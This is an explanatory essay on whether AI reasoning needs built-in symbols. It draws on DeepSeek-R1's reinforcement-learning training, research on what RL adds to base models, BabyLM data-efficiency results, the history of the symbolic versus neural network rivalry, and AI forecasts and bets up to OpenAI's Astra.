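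| Questions for reinforcement learning | 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus general requests |
| Checkers | Programs that compare an answer with the correct one or run code on test cases |

DeepSeek used models for much of this work. Most of the example answers that show reasoning came from an earlier version of the model, and DeepSeek kept only the correct and readable ones. For an initial set of a few thousand, human annotators rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. Another DeepSeek model chose the preferred answer in each of the 66,000 pairs.

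Ratings from a model are cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that generating and labelling a pair of answers costs one or two cents, so 66,000 pairs would cost roughly $700 to $1,300. Crowdworkers for one earlier collection of human data cost at least $60,000. But a model that rates answers learned its standards from human writing, and usually from human feedback, so people still guide the training indirectly.

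Companies now pay people mainly for work that is harder to automate. A program can test whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, explains that developers therefore pay professionals to write detailed standards for good work. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and criteria for judging other answers, with each task taking hours. Mercor, the company that hired them, says about 30,000 professionals work through it every week.

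Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to a report by The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or around $410 million in those six months, and it has several competitors. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives an example of the rates. In November, Mercor raised another $750 million. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

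Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or pieces of software with tasks and automatic scoring. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch AI newsletter, mention a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay a lot for each task, because training on it will use about $2,400 of computation. Mechanize has a commercial interest in such tasks, and its estimate assumes 64 attempts per task, the number it says R1 made. Guo and colleagues put R1's number at 16, which would reduce the estimate to $600.

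So today's best models get more than minimal guidance in training. In Ngo's terms, developers are paying heavily to construct good environments, which would be odd if nearly any environment would work. But the spending doesn't show how much guidance a model needs to reason, because much of it goes toward making models useful in particular jobs.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek also trained a version of R1, called R1-Zero, with much less help. It started from the same base model, which had only learned to predict text, and went straight to reinforcement learning without example answers or ratings. DeepSeek gave it a short instruction to reason first and then answer, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers.

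For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each one's reward with the average. Suppose all 16 have the right format and 4 are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reasoned.

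R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Using the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Both the 77.9% and 86.7% scores are well above the average human contestant's.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. Guo and colleagues present this as the model's own development, but they also report doubling the maximum length of its answers at step 8,200, when both its accuracy and the length of its answers jumped. The engineers didn't tell R1-Zero to reconsider its work, but raising the limit may have influenced when it did so.

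R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was bad at following detailed instructions. DeepSeek added human-style examples and ratings to R1 largely to fix such problems. In the end, they made little difference to mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. An intermediate version, trained on the first few thousand examples, fell to 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

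This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without people showing it how, but the model did not start from nothing. People wrote the questions and supplied the correct answers, and the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Its training data also included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether those answers mattered, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released before the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had trained in the ordinary way, so copied reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

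The base model still mattered a lot. In DeepSeek's early attempts, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Perhaps R1-Zero's base model could already solve most of those problems, but only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea with a measure called pass@k. It gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one attempt is right. Here is an invented example with two problems:

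| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better when each model gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can still solve only A.

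Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1), but the base models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but also causes it to lose some of them.

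A base model might guess a numerical answer correctly in 128 attempts, so researchers read the reasoning behind its rare successes. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 very hard problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in coding, where a program has to pass every test.

In contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from R1 beat its base model at every value of k. This training, called distillation, can therefore add methods that the smaller model lacked.

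#### Later evidence

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, also found that after reinforcement learning, more questions lost all their correct solutions than gained a first one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied how the answers change, using a 4-billion-parameter model whose AIME score reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token with the trained model's wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% with no other replacements.

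Replacing a few tokens can redirect a whole solution, but the base model generated the other 96%, which means it could already carry out most of the steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning can get stuck. Each of a model's 16 answers to a question is scored against their average reward, so if all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Across five models, this kind of training lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then gave the models worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability before each of three rounds of training. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. A little teaching can therefore make reinforcement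 learning much more productive, which suggests that the limit on what it can achieve isn't fixed.

Longer training may help too. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, because it concentrates on methods that already work, but can widen that range if training continues.

The evidence on combining skills is also mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of three to five problems if the example answers they had trained on earlier included chains of two. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve their results, even though the models could solve the individual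 problems.

On the other side, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on puzzles that involve combining three or four numbers to reach a target, and the models became much better at puzzles with five. They also learned to use patterns such as A/B + C that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising chains helped with both single operations and long chains, while practising single operations barely helped with long chains.

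The same thing happened with Lake and Baroni's made-up vocabularies. Networks get better at combining things when training makes them practise it, and people usually decide whether training includes that practice.

For small models, then, Yue and colleagues are mostly right about ordinary reinforcement learning. But "the base model could already do it" becomes a weak claim when a solution is long. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem is about 1 in 10^30, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. The model has gained the ability to solve the problem, even though it could already do each step half the time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* takes a similar view, that more reinforcement learning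 lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computation they used when answering.

The largest base models that Yue and colleagues tested in mathematics had 32 billion parameters, and developers have since put far more into reinforcement learning. It would be interesting to know how many attempts the base model behind OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture would have needed to find it.

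### Symbols in the training data

If much of a model's reasoning comes from its base model, that reasoning comes from text that people wrote. Griffiths and colleagues think this matters for the debate about symbols. When a page of algebra goes from 3x + 5 = 20 to 3x = 15 to x = 5, each line follows from the last by a rule that the page doesn't state. Training a network to predict such pages well strongly rewards learning the rule. Training it to predict what a computer program prints similarly rewards keeping track of the program's variables.

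Symbols can therefore enter a network through its data even if no designer builds them in. Griffiths and colleagues point out that this happens at several stages, since models train first on code and later on problems that symbolic programs check. Even the small networks that formed variables when given varied enough data had learned from sequences generated by a simple rule.

Griffiths and colleagues add that neural networks show these human-like abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems. An LLM's success therefore shows that a general network can learn symbolic skills from examples, but not that it would invent algebra without them. People rarely invent algebra either. Most learn it from teachers and textbooks, and it took many generations to develop.

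Still, children learn to talk without first reading millions of computer programs. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks need that much experience with symbols or could learn more as children do.

### How much language does a child need?

R1's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at the usual estimate of roughly three quarters of a word per token. Griffiths and colleagues' range for a human learner has an upper end of 100 million words. The model's training data was about 110,000 times that amount, and over a million times the lower end of the range.

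The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from a more realistic amount. The rules for 2026, set out by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, limit the main entries to 10 million or 100 million words. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes an entry that learns for itself how to split words into pieces. These are its results with 100 million words, next to those of a standard network from the organisers:

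| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Standard network | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| COMPS | Know which properties things have | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| EWoK | Use basic knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking | Remember where things are after several changes | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

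Both networks learned a fair amount of grammar without any built-in grammatical rules. They learned little about the world and scored close to chance on entity tracking, the test most like variable binding, because the model has to keep track of which thing is where. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) warns that the last two tests seem noisier than the others, so small differences on them mean little.

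The networks could go through the same text ten times, an advantage children don't have. But children can see and touch what people are talking about, and can ask questions. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese version of the challenge in which the winning team also trained its network to predict how words are pronounced. Chinese characters give a network little of this information, which children get by listening.

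#### What the gap says about innate structure

A learner that needs less data must have better assumptions about what to conclude from it. Griffiths and colleagues call these assumptions inductive biases, and mention evidence that babies are inclined to track objects and look for causes. The gap between how much data children and LLMs need is a strong reason to think that people start with useful biases that a transformer lacks.

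Those biases don't have to be symbols, just as the shared weights in a convolutional network aren't. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that are first trained on many small artificial languages and can then learn a new one from a few examples. The networks' bias is in their starting weights, with no explicit rules. Some of the gap may also come from what children see and do, rather than anything innate. Networks trained on video from wearable cameras don't yet have strong symbolic abilities, but those recordings don't let the networks act.

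*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes one aim of BabyLM as finding out which of these factors matter. If a network learned everything a child does from 100 million words without built-in symbols, innate symbols would be unnecessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might only mean that nobody has found the right general bias.

The gap also doesn't rule out producing AGI through large-scale training, unless the definition of AGI limits the training data. A company can give a network far more text than any child hears.

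### Which kinds of guidance build in symbols?

A useful test is whether the system could apply the rule to a new item before any training. The grandparent program passes, because it can apply the rule to Vork and Plim as soon as someone has written it. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine also passes. R1's architecture fails, because with random weights it can't apply any rule of algebra or grammar. The architecture has a bias that makes some things easier to learn, such as noticing that two tokens match, but this bias isn't a rule.

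Filtered text, questions and ratings don't count as built-in symbols either. They influence what the network learns, and Sutton would object to how much human knowledge they contain, but the network has to learn its own way of using them. The criteria that professionals write come closer because they are explicit rules, but a grader uses them to score answers, and they may never be given to the model. Answer checkers are symbolic programs, but developers can remove them when training ends.

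Worked solutions come closer to building in symbols because they show the model which step to take and when, but a model could memorise them without learning the rule. Artificial languages are the hardest case. A designer writes an exact grammar, generates thousands of examples from it and trains the network until it behaves as though it had the grammar. The network still learns its symbols, but the designer chose them. If a network could learn to use variables only through exercises like these, claim (a) would be only technically true, since the designer would still have had to work out the rules. R1-Zero is better evidence for the claim because its designers rewarded right answers without specifying the rules for reaching them.

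## How have researchers' predictions fared?

Supporters of symbolic AI and supporters of neural networks have predicted each other's failure since the 1950s. They have also competed for grants, jobs and places at conferences, and the winning side strongly influenced whose predictions other researchers believed.

### How money and prestige changed sides

Neural networks had an early success with the Perceptron, which learned to classify images. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it between 1957 and 1961 with money from the US Navy. The New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Researchers in symbolic AI also made bold claims. Herbert Simon announced that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas, according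 to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018).

From 1964 to 1974, a small group of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and the defence agency ARPA. The group included Minsky, who had built a neural network as a student. In 1969, he and Seymour Papert published a book about the limits of perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights.

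The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit has weights v and w and switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold t.

- If both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the unit must stay off, so t can't be negative.
- If only the first input is 1, the unit must switch on, so v is greater than t.
- If only the second input is 1, it must also switch on, so w is greater than t.
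- If both inputs are 1, it must stay off. But v + w is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so it switches on.

No choice of weights avoids this contradiction, but adding a second layer does. One unit can then detect "at least one input is 1", another can detect "both are 1", and the output unit can switch on when only the first of these is active.

Many researchers took the book to mean that neural networks had no future. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains this using interpretative flexibility, the idea that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, so evidence alone doesn't end a controversy. Researchers could take the proof about "exclusive or" as a reason to abandon neural networks or to find a way of training more layers. In a 1996 paper, Olazaran argues that the pessimistic interpretation became official because symbolic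 AI had established itself as an institution, with its own authorities and control over resources.

The controversy reopened in the 1980s. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which answered the old objection. Symbolic AI was also losing its commercial appeal. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, proved complicated and limited, and the market for them collapsed.

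Cardon and colleagues traced these changes through citations to about 106,000 publications on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic methods. Symbolic work dominated from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks overtook it in the mid-1990s. That timing is surprising because neural network researchers had some of their worst years between 1995 and 2007, when conferences rejected their papers and few institutions would support them. But the count used keywords such as "perceptron" and "expert system", so it probably includes many engineers who used small networks for practical jobs. Their citations wouldn't have made computer vision conferences more likely to accept papers from neural network researchers such as Yann LeCun.

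Neural networks gained prestige in 2012, at a contest for recognising objects in photographs. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the leading systems had error rates of about 27%, and that Hinton's team then won with 17%, using a deep neural network. After the win, experts in the room objected that the method couldn't work for certain kinds of image.

Olazaran's explanation fits the 1960s better than 2012. Institutional power can determine who gets funding, but a ten-point lead is hard to explain that way when everyone used the same photographs and scoring.

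### Marcus's wall and the optimists' deadlines

In March 2022, Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In a passage quoted by kromem, a hostile forum commenter, he wrote that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense in models larger than GPT-3. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better at reasoning, and models have continued to improve. If Marcus meant that neural networks would soon stop getting better at reasoning, he was wrong.

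A narrower version of his prediction was more accurate, because making base language models bigger did little for their ARC-AGI scores until developers added reinforcement learning and more computation per puzzle. But these methods also improve the performance of neural networks, and the essay's title was about deep learning as a whole.

Marcus then offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander refused because he agreed that they would find them. His own prediction was that the next version of the image generator DALL-E would fix particular mistakes.

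Marcus used a similar standard in 2025, when he wrote in *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that GPT-5 would have impressed him if users had gone a week without finding lots of ridiculous errors. Users found some within hours. This was a fair test of OpenAI's publicity, but it couldn't show whether the errors came from a lack of symbols or from something that more training would fix.

Optimists have missed deadlines too. *2025 in AI predictions* checks several forecasts for that year:

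- Elon Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025. The verdict is "mostly false", with the caveat that AI's uneven abilities make this hard to judge.
- Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did.
- Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. It didn't.

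McLau's forecast looks better in hindsight, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about nine months after the deadline. Forecasts made at 60% should also fail 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence about the forecaster's skill.

Some predictions have not yet reached their deadlines. After Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged him to bet on it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses a forecast with a much earlier deadline. Anthropic expects that by early 2027 there will be AI that is more skilled than the most capable people, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This forecast is detailed enough that people should be able to tell whether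 it has failed.

People who design tests for AI can also underestimate how quickly it will improve. Chollet thought a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, but it took about six months.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus made a more careful bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agree that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

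| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, summarise it accurately and explain its characters and plot twist | Ordinary adults |
| Answer similar questions about a new novel | Ordinary adults |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts | Ordinary adults |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
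| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Experts |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | The very best people |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | The very best people |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries | The very best people |
| Convert proofs from mathematics papers into a form that software can check | The very best people |

The tasks can't all go to completely separate systems, and each is limited to about $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide who wins. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, while Marcus gives $2,000 if he loses. Both promised to donate the full amount whoever wins, so neither was betting to make money. In purely financial terms, Brundage would need to be more than 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile.

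Other people were less confident that Brundage would win. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, which had 54 participants, gave him a 17% chance. Forecasts on related questions were 99% that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and 90% for converting proofs. The forecasters seem to have had less doubt that AI would gain these abilities than that it would complete enough of the tasks by the bet's deadline.

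On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. That would also make him right about 2025, when he had predicted that no single system would do more than four by the end of the year. His September assessment now looks too strict, or at least out of date, for two tasks:

- **Games.** Several models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are simple, and the bet covers almost any video game.
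- **Proofs.** AI has produced Lean versions of many difficult new proofs. The bet requires it to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, restricted to papers that rely on results already in formal libraries or easy to add to them.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 could count towards a third task. Navier–Stokes is an important problem, but the judges will have to decide whether solving it was "paradigm-shifting" and how much people helped. AI agents have written programs as large as web browsers and compilers, but these had bugs. The tasks about films, novels, biographies and legal briefs require reliability, so a few impressive examples won't be enough.

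Brundage can win without the prize-winning books and screenplays if AI does all eight of the other tasks. The result wouldn't settle the dispute about symbols, because a winning system could use Python and Lean. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI could then say that Marcus was right about symbols even though he lost the bet.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed a broader group and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students.

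According to The Decoder, 76% thought scaling up existing AI systems was unlikely to produce AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would be insufficient. These may not be percentages of the whole sample, because AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on. For example, just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on AI with physical bodies.

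One of the reasoning questions asked how much symbolic AI would be needed to reach human-level reasoning:

| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50% | 61.8% |
| At least 75% (also included in the row above) | 24.8% |

A majority of those who answered thought at least half of the methods should be symbolic. If everyone who chose the topic answered this question, that majority was about 160 people, or a third of all respondents.

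It is unclear what they meant by "half". A language model that spends much of its time running Python programs might qualify, and so might a system with hand-written logic at its core. Only the second would conflict with claim (a), that designers need not build symbols in.

Many respondents also thought fashion had too much influence on research, a complaint that neural network researchers could have made about funding in 1970. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter led by Rodney Brooks, 79% disagreed that perceptions of AI match its real abilities, and 74% said that hype drives the direction of research. Only 36% of the sample answered this part, and the chapter warns that they were self-selected.

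AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and well before the proofs of 2026. The respondents were mostly academics, and some have probably changed their minds since. Reasoning models had been available for only a few months when the survey was published. If respondents didn't count reinforcement learning for reasoning among "existing" methods, later progress doesn't show that the 76% were wrong.

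### The people betting against larger language models

Some of the best-known critics of scaling now have a lot of money to test their ideas. The news site Transformer describes several companies that had raised funds by mid-2026:

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
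| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Neurosymbolic AI | $13.5 million |

Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He wants to build world models, which predict what will happen in an environment, usually as a result of some action. These networks would predict a compressed description of a scene instead of every pixel or word, so that they can leave out unimportant details. A robot could then try out an action in its world model before doing it for real.

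Silver, who led the reinforcement learning programme at Google DeepMind, wants systems that learn entirely from experience. His main example is AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying any human games and then beat a leading chess program. Sutton, Silver's former teacher, recommends a similar approach.

LeCun and Silver are betting on neural networks other than language models. Their companies and the other two that don't use symbolic methods together raised over $3.3 billion, about 250 times as much as Unreasonable Labs, which does. Five companies are a small sample, but the gap suggests that investors who doubt scaling mostly prefer a different way to train networks over a return to symbols.

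Cao wants to add a symbolic procedure to language models. He compares a model to a net that always has some holes, however densely developers weave it. He thinks people have new ideas by constantly changing a web of concepts in their minds, which a model with fixed weights can't do. When an engineer asked the company's hybrid system to design a strong, light and flexible sheet, it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. This example gives little reason to prefer the hybrid, because Transformer's journalists got something similar from Claude Opus 4.8, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

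Leaders of the scaling era have also become less certain about scaling. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, but gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Neither view implies that the missing ideas are symbolic.

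Marcus still expects AGI to come from something other than language models. In December 2025 he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). One of his objections was that developers can't really align them, that is, make them reliably do what people want.

### How both sides claimed Astra

OpenAI introduced Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that nobody yet knew how well Astra would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. Supporters of scaling saw Astra as a general-purpose network that had taught itself games it had never seen.

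On the same day, Marcus called the launch "*extraordinarily* vindicating" for his own side. He had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and ARC Prize had just reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models made of logical rules. But he described his whole assessment as very tentative. He didn't know how robust this ability was, which he considered the key question, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks.

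Both sides are partly right because they are addressing different claims. Astra's notes are good evidence that symbols are useful for this kind of problem, as Marcus has long said. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no designer wrote the notation or the rules, so the notes also support claim (a). Astra confirms Marcus's prediction that successful AI would use symbols. However, unless OpenAI built in more than it has disclosed, Astra counts against his argument that engineers would need to build hybrids because ordinary deep learning wouldn't be enough.

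Astra isn't the first model Marcus has claimed as a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. In July 2025 he published *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. When LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models, Marcus called that a vindication too in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, because the company's plans reminded him of his own 2020 proposal. These claims are easy to make and hard to refute when "neurosymbolic" covers any network that runs code.

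The scaling hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it includes no estimate of how much computation and data would be enough. After any failure, a supporter can argue that the model needed more. Scaling laws don't provide that estimate, since they predict only a model's loss.

The older technical claims were easier to test. Minsky and Papert were right that a single layer can't compute "exclusive or", but people wrongly concluded from this that neural networks had no future. Marcus was right that a standard network trained only on even numbers wouldn't learn to copy odd ones, but networks with shared weights could. Both claims were correct about one kind of network, and people went wrong when they extended them to all neural networks.

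A useful prediction about symbols today would have to specify who supplies them. For instance, Marcus could name a kind of unfamiliar problem and predict that, through a specific date, models will keep failing at it unless designers add a symbolic component. OpenAI could make Astra's result more informative by publishing how it trained the model. If its engineers wrote the procedure for building those symbolic world models, Marcus would have a much stronger case.
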